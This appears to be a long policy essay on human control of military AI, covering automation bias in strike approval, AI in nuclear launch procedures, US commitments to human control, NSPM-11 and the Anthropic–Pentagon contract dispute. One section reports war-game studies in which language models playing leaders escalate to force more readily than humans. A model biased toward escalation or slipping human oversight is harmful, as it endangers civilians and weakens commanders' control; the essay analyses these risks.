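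These results are evidence against the idea that soldiers simply accept whatever an AI system recommends. But a participant who trusts an intelligence officer more than a program may not have checked the recommendations of either. Explanations that make people more willing to approve strikes are an improvement only if they do not also make bad recommendations more persuasive.

Research on automation bias outside the military is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The effect was much weaker among experts doing tasks from their own work, and several of the studies that found it had used online workers, who had little reason to check the advice carefully. These results are encouraging for trained officers, provided they have time to use their expertise. In an experiment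 described by the Modern War Institute, flight crews given wrong automated cues followed them more often than crews who used a paper checklist, and talked less with one another before deciding. Adding reviewers may therefore help less than expected if they all defer to the same system.

Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review that found people make more of these errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better software could therefore make fewer bad recommendations but also make reviewers less likely to notice those that remain.

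### An illustrative day with 1,000 recommendations

In a hypothetical example, a program makes 1,000 recommendations a day, and 50 of them (5 percent) are wrong. One reviewer has 30 seconds for each and catches half of the errors, so she rejects 25 bad targets and approves the other 25. If she never rejects a good target, she approves 975 recommendations, of which about 2.6 percent are wrong.

That error rate adds up to 175 wrong approvals a week. The targets might include some empty sheds and a school.

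| Illustrative case | Wrong recommendations a day | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer catches half the errors | 50 | 25 |
| A second reviewer, using separate evidence, catches half the rest | 50 | 12 or 13 |
| A second reviewer sees only the same faulty record | 50 | 25 |
| The software's error rate halves, but the reviewer stops checking | 25 | 25 |
| The number of recommendations doubles | 100 | 50 |

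In the fourth case, the software has improved a great deal, but the strikes are no more accurate. An official could still truthfully say that a human approved every target. The last case rests on the optimistic assumption that the reviewer works just as well with half the time.

More careful review would require more staff. At 30 seconds per target, one person could review 1,000 targets in eight hours and twenty minutes without a break. At ten minutes per target, the same work would take about 167 hours, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. That is about the size of the whole 18th Airborne Corps cell, so careful review could reverse some of the staff reductions that made the software attractive.

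The result in the example depends most on the share of errors the reviewer catches, and no public data establish that share for American targeting. Steve Feldstein, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, has asked to what extent the Pentagon is checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Without such checks, commanders can't know what share of errors their reviewers catch.

### The dispute over human approval

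There are good reasons to think a trained officer's approval is enough. She has the legal power to refuse, and the available experiments on military subjects suggest she will not automatically follow the software. She is also rarely the only check, since analysts and lawyers should have examined a fixed target before it reaches her.

People also make deadly targeting errors without AI. In August 2021, an American strike in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified its targets. Lawfare, a website on national security law, mentions this strike in arguing that the problem at Minab was the Pentagon's targeting process rather than any use of AI. AI can also help with review by checking intelligence or detecting changes between old and new images. The children at Minab might still be alive if Central Command had used it to compare the Minab record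 with public maps.

At a September 2026 hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, witnesses challenged the assumption that human approval is enough. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, as Military Times reported. She said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, and that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that this speed can make it hard to establish afterward whether anyone exercised real judgment before a strike.

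Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, pointed out that systems that rely on statistical inference can produce very different outputs after small changes in their inputs, and that it can be hard to reconstruct why they made a particular recommendation. A reviewer who has learned how ordinary software fails may not recognize these failures. Chapa recommended more AI education across the military and specialized training for people who work in targeting and intelligence.

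The commission opened the hearing with a story from Kirkuk, Iraq. In 2004 an Army squad leader, Nick Ellison, met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic, and told his soldiers not to shoot the men, who turned out to be celebrating their brother's wedding.

The story shows what human judgment can add, but it supports a narrower conclusion than critics of AI might want, because Ellison was there. An officer reviewing a target on a screen hundreds of miles away cannot see panic in a man's eyes, whether a program or an analyst put the target there. Her judgment is valuable if she has another source of information about the target.

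The two sides disagree more about how reviewers behave under pressure than about what the law requires. Defenders of human approval expect officers to notice bad recommendations and stop them, while critics expect speed and volume to prevent this. The experiments support the defenders when the task is short and the reviewer has her own evidence. Minab supports the critics, though its reviewers seem to have lacked current evidence, a problem that predates AI. Neither provides much evidence about how well an officer reviews recommendations after hundreds of approvals and more than a week of war.

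### What would count as real review

Both sides could probably accept three conditions for real review, although they would disagree about how strictly to apply them.

The reviewer needs enough time to check something that could change her mind, and how much is enough depends on the target. A crew defending a ship may have only seconds, but a building that has been on a target list for ten years leaves time for a new satellite image and a phone call. If recommendations arrive faster than officers can review them, the commander should slow them down or add reviewers, unless waiting would put people in danger. A missile launcher can escape during a delay, which is a good reason for a shorter check on launchers but not on naval bases, which can't move.

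The Cove illustrates the problem with the example of an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike. An allied unit has spent sixteen hours studying the target, the software reports a confidence of 0.94, and her lawyer has 30 seconds to advise her. She has no time to repeat the unit's work, but she can ask whether the evidence would identify a lawful target without the AI's recommendation. This is the first question in a script The Cove proposes for military lawyers.

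The Minab strike suggests that independent information matters even more than time. A second database that copies the first adds little, and so does a second officer who reads the same summary. For a fixed site, the reviewer could require a recent image and a search of public sources by someone who has not seen the recommendation. The military already has an optional process, target vetting, for checking the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, according to The Decoder. It is unclear whether Central Command used it before the Minab strike. Making vetting mandatory for fixed targets near civilian buildings would be a modest reform.

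The reviewer must also be free to refuse, and a refusal must stop the strike until someone with authority and new evidence overrules it. A quota for approved targets would weaken that freedom, and so would a commander who asks officers to explain only their refusals. Superiors should also ask for the reasons behind some approvals.

The Pentagon could test whether reviewers meet all three conditions by occasionally inserting false recommendations into exercises, much as airport security tests screeners with fake images of weapons. Doing this during real operations would be dangerous without a reliable way to remove the false targets before anyone fired. The Pentagon could then measure how many errors reviewers catch, and whether they catch fewer as the software improves or the pace increases. Officers who want to defend the present system should welcome the test, because it could provide evidence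 that they are right.

Records would help too. The Cove suggests that, for every strike based on an AI recommendation, units record the model, its confidence and the evidence that people checked. Klasing wants the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties to include any involvement of AI. But in May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that funding for a platform to manage data on civilian harm had ended and that a senior steering committee on the subject had stopped meeting.

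These conditions also apply to a president deciding whether to begin a war. He often has days to decide, and he can refuse any recommendation, but independent information may be harder to get. The Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of an intelligence agency might all advise him to strike after reading assessments from the same program. He could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation, so he needs to ask each of them what evidence they have from other sources.

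## Nuclear launch and the requirement of a human decision

Nuclear launch is the clearest case for requiring a human decision, because there is little doubt about which human has to make it. In the United States, only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons, and nobody can reverse the effects of that order. The President would choose from prepared plans, and so would decide broadly what to strike as well as whether to strike.

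The legal basis for this "sole authority" is surprisingly thin. The Congressional Research Service treats the authority as inherent in the President's role as commander in chief, while the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* attributes it largely to policy tradition. In 1948 the National Security Council adopted a paper that left the decision to "the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required", and the Pentagon reaffirmed the principle in a 2024 report to Congress. The best-documented exception is Eisenhower's predelegation of this authority to his commanders.

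The President needs nobody's agreement to order a nuclear launch, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. Officers must obey only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

In a poll that the Federation of American Scientists cites, 61 percent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the President having sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. This concern differs from the concern about AI. Many critics of sole authority want more people involved in the decision, but a human-decision requirement guarantees only one and does not protect against a president who is drunk, confused or reckless.

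### From warning to launch

A missile from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that time. If the President wants to launch before the missiles land, every step below has to fit into those minutes.

Satellites and radars detect a possible launch, and operators judge whether it is real. If it looks like an attack, the President joins an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other military leaders, who give him their assessment and explain his options. An aide who stays close to him carries the "football", a case that reportedly contains a book of war plans. He can choose one of these plans or, if there is time, ask Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, to prepare another. He then identifies himself to the Pentagon with codes from a card called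 the "biscuit" and gives the order. STRATCOM then readies the weapons and carries out the order.

The Congressional Research Service's account does not divide the 30 minutes among the steps, but it cites some analysts' estimates that the President would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information, review his options and decide. That leaves roughly 20 minutes for everything else. If the other steps took just as long during a 15-minute attack from the sea, the President would have no time left. The staff would have to work much faster, or he would have to accept that the first missiles would land before he could respond.

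The president is allowed to accept that. Bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis, and missiles on submarines might survive an attack on American territory. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, says that the United States can launch during an attack but does not rely on doing so, and that it expects time for "full deliberation" in the most plausible scenarios. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review* welcomes the policy of being able to absorb a first attack, but objects that the forces are still set up so that a president could have only ten minutes to decide. Both descriptions can be true, because the policy does not require a quick launch but the forces still allow one. A frightened president might launch quickly even though, under the policy, he does not need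 to.

A president who wanted to use nuclear weapons first would not face this deadline, because no attack would be under way. He could deliberate for days, and he still would not need anyone's consent.

The codes identify the President but cannot show whether he has understood the briefing. They are not fully reliable even as identification, because they can be lost. After Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away the clothes that held his code card, and the FBI recovered it from the trash. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months.

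### Where AI could enter

AI could be used at four points in this procedure, and at three of them it would affect what the President knows or which options he has before he decides.

Early-warning systems are already partly automated, but people still interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or detect readings that suggest a sensor is malfunctioning. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, so helping to identify false alarms is probably the most useful job for AI in the launch procedure.

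*Assessment.* A real launch could be an attack on the United States, an attack on another country, or a test. Agahi points out that telling these apart requires an understanding of politics and military context that an AI system may lack. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit nevertheless plans technology that would combine data from satellites, radar and other intelligence sources, and find connections that analysts might miss.

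The President can ask for a new plan only if there is time to prepare one. Software that drafted plans faster could give him a smaller or more precise response than the prepared plans offer. It could also narrow his choices if it ranked the plans, because a president with eight minutes to decide may not have time to consider the lower-ranked ones. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, warns in the group's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that speed may endanger human oversight of the plans as well as of the final decision.

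*Transmission.* AI could detect intruders in the networks that carry the order. A detection error could block a genuine order or, much worse, let a forged one through. A forged order does not come from the President, so his own decision offers no protection against it.

It is hard to tell how far the military has gone in using AI for nuclear operations. Kimball quotes STRATCOM's commander as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral to USSTRATCOM’s mission", because they help interpret vast streams of data. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though work continues in areas such as cybersecurity for nuclear communications. The two statements are compatible if STRATCOM mostly uses AI for general analysis, but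 the commander's remark does not specify which data streams he meant.

AI may also influence events before the first warning. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that assurances about a human in the loop have drawn attention away from AI's use in "left of launch" operations, in which the military tries to predict an enemy launch or disable the missiles beforehand. A prediction could give the President days instead of minutes to decide. But it is weaker evidence than a missile in flight, because radar cannot yet confirm it, and it could lead the President to attack a country that was not about to attack the United States.

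### The written commitments

Since 2022, the US government has publicly committed four times to keeping humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons. These commitments differ considerably in wording and legal force.

| Commitment | Operative words or substance | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human stays "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Executive policy, which a later administration can replace |
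| Framework issued with National Security Memorandum 25, October 2024 | Agencies may not use AI to "remove a human 'in the loop'" from those same actions | Bound agencies, with no waivers, until a president rescinded it |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | People must keep control of nuclear weapons | Political commitment, not a treaty |
| Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 | AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" | Statute, but only a statement of policy |

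Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached their understanding in Lima, Peru. Scharre and Depp call it a "valuable first step", and for China it was a new public position. The understanding has no means of verifying compliance. It also covers only control over the use of the weapons, so a government could comply while handing its warning and assessment to software.

The statute came a month later. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* is titled "Sense of Congress" and declares a policy about what AI "should not" do. It names three things to protect: the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". It prohibits no particular system and sets no penalty, so a member of Congress could fairly accuse a president of violating the policy but would have little to enforce.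 The text is weaker than some descriptions of it. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) described it as requiring positive human action, and Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, from an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, announced that it "ensures" AI will strengthen human decision-making.

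Section 1638 also protects less of the procedure than the Nuclear Posture Review does. The review covers actions critical to *informing* the President's decision, which should include warning and assessment, while Section 1638 refers to the *execution* of decisions he has already made. Suppose the Pentagon replaced the officers who assess warnings with a program, but the President still had to give the order and crews still had to turn their keys. That would violate any natural reading of the review, but it might comply with the statute, unless one read "nuclear safeguards" broadly enough to include the warning system.

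Donald Trump's memorandum of June 2026 removed part of this structure. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) does not mention nuclear weapons, but it rescinds Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", which it does not list. That guidance likely includes the framework quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, since the Biden administration issued it to implement Memorandum 25. If so, NSPM-11 rescinded the only flat prohibition among the four.

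The other three survived the memorandum, but they are not equally durable. A president cannot repeal section 1638, and NSPM-11 requires agencies to implement the memorandum consistently with applicable law. The Nuclear Posture Review was a separate Pentagon document, so the rescission does not seem to cover it. But each new review supersedes the guidance in the last one, as the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2023) notes of the 2018 and 2022 editions. The understanding with Xi was never a legal obligation, and its value now depends on whether Trump and Xi choose to honor it. None of this changed the President's sole authority, which is older than all four texts.

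The rescission could matter little. NSPM-11 ordered a classified annex within 90 days and a separate policy on AI in national security systems. Either could restore the ban, and secret nuclear procedures may already contain a stricter one. But a secret rule can't reassure an adversary who doesn't know about it, and a public commitment can. The administration could restore the old sentence in a one-page document without giving up any use of AI that it has publicly said it wants.

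### What Petrov's decision protected against

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Protocol required the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to pass this on as a confirmed attack, but he refused. He expected an American first strike to begin with hundreds or thousands of missiles, so five seemed far too few. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches.

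Petrov, who is often cited as proof that a human must make the launch decision, worked at the warning stage and had no authority to launch anything. His superiors would have had to decide on a response. The Soviet Union could have automated his job while still allowing only the head of state to order a launch. The episode is therefore a much better argument for the American review's requirement that humans be involved in "informing" the President's decision than for allowing only the President to order a launch.

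The Petrov incident also shows how human judgment helped. Petrov had no better sensor than the computer, but he had an idea of how a nuclear war would start, and the report did not fit it. Engineers could now program software to doubt any attack of fewer than a hundred missiles, but an enemy who learned of this rule could attack with ninety. Petrov's reasoning had the same weakness, since a small strike meant to kill the Soviet leadership would have looked much like what he saw. However, an enemy could not have studied his reasoning in advance and planned around it.

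Petrov's own account suggests that the safeguard was fragile. "They were lucky it was me on shift that night," he told the BBC, as Arab News recounts, and he believed that nobody would have objected if he had passed the report on. Another officer might well have followed the protocol, so having a person on duty did not guarantee refusal, although replacing Petrov with a program would have removed the chance of it. Modern software might also have recognized the sunlight and never raised the alarm. The best protection against this kind of error is probably a program that tests the signal combined with an officer who is free to reject the program's conclusion.

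### What Perimeter was for

The Soviet Union also feared that an American first strike might kill everyone with authority to order a response, a fear no officer like Petrov could relieve. Its answer was Perimeter, often called Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz in *Armageddon on Autopilot*, the system was meant to ensure a counterstrike even if the leadership had been destroyed.

Accounts of how the Soviet Perimeter system worked vary. In the common version, Soviet leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker. In other versions, it could launch without them.

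A strict requirement that the head of state decide does not protect against the loss of the leadership, and it may be a weakness, because an enemy who believed that killing one person would prevent retaliation would have a reason to try. Governments can reduce that incentive by naming successors, delegating launch authority to commanders in advance, or automating retaliation. Of these, only automation takes the decision away from people. In the common account of Perimeter, the officers would have known very little, but they could have refused to launch if the ground shook and no other evidence suggested a war. That freedom would also have made retaliation less certain, so a planner who cared only about deterrence might have preferred to leave the officers out.

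Perimeter plausibly also made Soviet leaders more willing to wait before launching, because leaders who are sure of retaliating after their own deaths have less reason to act on the first warning. If a report like the one in 1983 had reached them, they could have taken more time to see whether anything exploded. This benefit depends on Perimeter never mistaking an accident or a conventional attack for nuclear war, which nobody can test under real conditions.

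Automation can serve offensive aims too. Schwartz and Horowitz presented members of the British parliament and the public with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO countries with a nuclear strike if they help Estonia. Participants found the threat more convincing, and were more likely to back down, when it came through an automated system. Automation makes the threat both more convincing and more dangerous because a leader who has truly handed the decision to a machine cannot stop the strike at the last moment, even though he would have every reason to do so if NATO helped Estonia anyway. A survey about an imaginary crisis cannot establish how real governments would behave, but it identifies a reason why a state might want to break a promise of human control.

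ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with former American arms control officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, discusses why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. The United States has little reason to automate as long as enough submarines would survive an attack and someone with lawful authority could reach them. Lowther and McGiffin, who want an American Dead Hand, doubt that anyone with that authority could reach the submarines after a surprise attack. Better communications and a more dispersed line of successors would address that concern with less risk than an automatic launch.

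### Language models in war games

Researchers have also had language models play leaders in simulated crises. ChinaTalk introduces its discussion of these experiments by claiming that AI systems in war games are "more trigger-happy than humans". If that is true of the models a government would use, it is a strong reason not to let one decide whether to launch, but weaker evidence about what would happen if one advised a president.

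How often a model escalates depends partly on how the game is set up. A model told to win, and given ten military moves and two diplomatic ones, may choose force for reasons that have little to do with how it would judge a real crisis. The human players used for comparison have nothing at stake either, but they may hold back because they know what a nuclear explosion does to a city or because colleagues are watching. Developers also replace their models every few months, so an escalation rate measured on one model may not apply to its successor.

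The bigger difference is that the model plays the leader in the simulations, whereas an AI adviser at STRATCOM would more likely summarize reports or draft plans than choose whether to launch. A bias toward force could still appear in that work, for instance if the model described an ambiguous radar track as hostile or listed the largest strike first. Because counting simulated launches cannot measure that bias, a better experiment would give experienced officials the same crisis with and without the model's advice and compare their decisions. The algorithm aversion found among Israeli military personnel suggests that a model biased toward force might not persuade such officials, but participants in those experiments did not have to decide whether to start a nuclear war.

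### Whether the President decides if software chooses what he sees

Suppose a president learns during the conference that forty missiles are approaching, that the assessment is 97 percent certain, and that he has eight minutes to decide. A program has merged the sensor data, discarded what it classified as noise, calculated the percentage and ranked the three responses in front of him. Officers read the results aloud, and the president, who is free to refuse, gives the order himself. This satisfies every public commitment to human control on paper, even though he has no way to find out if the program is wrong.

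Critics conclude that a human decision means very little under these conditions. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that human launch authority will be meaningful only if agreements between states turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

One reply is that presidents have always depended on filtered information. Officers summarize radar data for them, and those officers relied on computers long before anyone called the software AI. The filter that failed in 1983 was an ordinary early-warning system, and a better program might have caught the error. The President also knows things the program may not, such as what the Russian leader told him that morning. If American forces can absorb a first attack, he can also wait, because a doubtful warning does not force him to choose between launching and surrendering.

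This reply is right that an unfiltered stream of sensor data would leave a president less able to decide, and that a more accurate filter would help. But it understates the role of people in the older filters. They worked at several points and could each object, and Petrov was one of them in the Soviet system. If AI helps these people, the President gets more accurate information and they can still object, but if it replaces them, he may receive a cleaner report with fewer chances for anyone to notice that it makes no sense.

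Combining the data could also weaken an existing safeguard. The Nuclear Posture Review bases its confidence in American warning on "survivable and redundant sensors". Satellites and radars fail in different ways, so when both report an attack, it is probably real. If one program merges their data before any person sees them, a single error in that program can make the two sensors appear to agree. The Pentagon could preserve the redundancy by having separate crews read the satellite and radar data without seeing the merged assessment. The officer who briefs the President would then report any disagreement between the crews before giving him a percentage. This would take perhaps half a minute, a significant part of the eight minutes available, but it would help him judge whether to trust the warning more than anything else he could learn in that time.

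The President can wait only if the forces that would retaliate can survive an attack. Some analysts argue that prompt launch options strengthen deterrence and that no president would mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack. Others would give up those options so that nobody could launch in haste. A president can decide privately, before any crisis, not to launch on a warning alone, without settling that dispute. His confidence in that decision would rest largely on submarines that an enemy cannot find, and ChinaTalk has discussed whether future AI could make them detectable. If it did, a president might have to act on the software's first report, even though the law still left the decision entirely to him.

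## How presidential memoranda and contracts assert command over military AI

Private companies build most of the advanced AI that American forces use. The President does not command those companies, but he can tell agencies which AI to buy and how to use it, and the agencies can write his terms into their contracts. Joe Biden used this power mainly to restrict the agencies, while Donald Trump has used it mainly to restrict their suppliers. One supplier, Anthropic, has taken the Pentagon to court.

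### Biden's memorandum and its banned uses

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. Its full title, listed in AGORA's database of AI policies (*National Security Memorandum on AI*), combines American leadership in AI with "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness". Paul Scharre of CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, observed that much of the memorandum concerned the risk of falling behind competitors. He thought it significant that the drafters also acknowledged that AI could cause accidental harm.

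The detailed restrictions were in a framework that the White House issued with the memorandum. Besides the nuclear ban already described, it prohibited agencies from using AI to:

- track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or unlawfully suppress free speech
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their race, sex, religion or similar characteristics
- infer a person's religion, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data alone
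- infer a person's emotional state without a lawful and justified reason
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status
- circulate intelligence reports based only on AI output without warning the reader
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff responsible for the estimate.

The framework's rule on casualty estimates was the one closest to the decision to fire. An officer who approves a strike relies on an estimate of how many civilians are nearby, and the rule required a trained person to be accountable for that estimate. The rule was apparently still in force when an American missile hit the school in Minab, because Trump did not rescind Biden's memorandum until June 2026. It is not publicly known whether software produced the casualty estimate for that strike.

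Agencies could use AI for "high-impact" purposes if they took extra precautions. A use was high-impact if officials relied on the AI's output as a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger national security, human rights, safety or similar interests. Examples included classifying someone as a suspected terrorist and identifying people in real time from biometric data alone for military action. Targeting software such as Maven would plausibly have met the general definition.

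Before a high-impact use, an agency had to weigh the risks and benefits, test the system in realistic conditions and get an independent evaluation. It then had to train the operators, monitor the system and make sure people oversaw its decisions. Each agency also had to keep an annual inventory of these uses and appoint a chief AI officer, who could waive some of the precautions but none of the bans.

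The framework did not specify who had to approve a strike. Its overseers worked for the executive branch, and a later president could withdraw it without asking Congress, as Trump appears to have done.

### The four pillars of NSPM-11

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. In a fact sheet issued the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House complained that Biden's memorandum had imposed "ideological mandates" and left troops dependent on single vendors. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. That is a fair summary of the change in emphasis, although Biden had wanted speed too.

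The four pillars of the White House text are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". Adaptation means using many commercial and open-source suppliers, and building or customizing systems where commercial products are unsuitable. Assurance requires AI to be reliable, robust, "steerable" and "controllable", and to pass rigorous testing. Accountability forbids using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance.

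The assurance pillar also bars interference by suppliers. Through contracts "or other means", agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". It is unclear whether that last phrase applies only to modification, but the fact sheet applies it to disabling and degrading as well. On that reading, a supplier could keep a way to shut down a faulty model, as long as any shutdown required the government's approval.

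This standard applies to what a company can do, regardless of its intentions. A supplier that sincerely promised never to interfere would still fall short if it kept a remote off switch it could use on its own.

As far as the law allows, the Pentagon and the other agencies must enforce the pillars by terminating contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, even if those companies are only subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, for example for urgent operations, and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring predicts in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that agencies will turn the pillars into contract requirements.

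The memorandum doesn't list the conduct for which a company would lose its contracts. Secretly altering several deployed models would surely qualify. Insisting on the same usage limit in every contract might also qualify, if officials considered the limit an unnecessary barrier to adoption. A supplier can't tell how officials would treat the second case, so it has a reason to concede early.

### Command and accountability under NSPM-11

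NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control to accomplish a lawful objective. The word "individuals" implies that software cannot be part of the chain. But the definition names no offices, unlike the 1986 statute, and does not specify which decisions an individual must make.

Suppose an admiral launches a swarm of drones with permission to attack any enemy warship in a large area for two days. Everyone with authority over the swarm is a properly designated individual, so on a literal reading the arrangement respects the chain of command, even though no person chooses a target after the launch. The requirement that AI be controllable might be stricter. The memorandum defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This could rule out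 drones that nobody can contact, but an official could argue that correcting the software after the drones return is enough.

The memorandum sets no rule on who must approve a lethal engagement. The updated Directive 3000.09 might set one, and commanders can do so through rules of engagement.

The memorandum's accountability clause is also narrower than it first appears. It makes commanders and agency heads answerable for ensuring that their subordinates meet "these obligations", meaning those in the same paragraph on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, civil liberties and privacy. The clause would cover an officer who used AI to spy unlawfully on Americans, but not one who approved a strike on a school because she trusted an outdated record. She would still be answerable under military law, which the memorandum does not change. The fact sheet describes the pillar more broadly, as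 reinforcing a chain of command that runs from the people through the President to the warfighter.

In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC calls even the memorandum's civil liberties wording "lip service", and the memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce that wording in court.

It is mostly unclear which of the memorandum's deadlines the government met. Besides the update of Directive 3000.09, which has not been published, officials had to finish the classified annex, the policy for AI in national security systems and a roadmap for computing resources by about 3 September. The government could have finished the annex on time without the public knowing. Officials had until about 3 October to produce faster procurement procedures, a joint strategy on AI risks and standard testing methods. They had to send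 the strategy and the testing methods to the White House for review before publishing them, so they may have met that deadline even if neither has been published.

### How the dispute with Anthropic developed

NSPM-11 came three months after the Pentagon tried to exclude a major supplier, and the memorandum's clauses on suppliers were probably written with that dispute in mind. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest account of the dispute. Lin noted that most of the facts were undisputed.

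American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. While those limits applied, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

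That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier in a memorandum on AI strategy, which ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into any Pentagon contract for AI services. The order appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

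Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The act lets the government direct private industry for national defense. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to the military and the other that it was essential.

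Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, a few hours before American forces attacked Iran, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply chain designation. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized this ban.

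The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal. American forces kept using Claude in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report summarized in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon at about the time of the break with Anthropic, reportedly with a "safety layer". In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater", though as the head of a rival company he was not a neutral judge. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. The White House fact sheet mentions these agreements but not their terms. If officials followed Hegseth's January order, each agreement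 lets the Pentagon use the product for any lawful purpose.

### The lawsuits

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and on 9 March the company challenged one designation in San Francisco and the other in Washington.

In San Francisco, Judge Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied the company notice and a chance to respond. The statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She read this as aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement about contract terms. The government's explanation for its actions was a four-page memo by Michael. Pentagon rules assign such risk assessments to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written this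 one while negotiating with the company.

Lin did reject one of Anthropic's broader claims, finding that the company had not shown that the President clearly exceeded his constitutional authority when he told agencies to stop using its products. She also stressed that the Pentagon could choose another vendor.

In the Washington case, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the second designation. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, reprints part of the order. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

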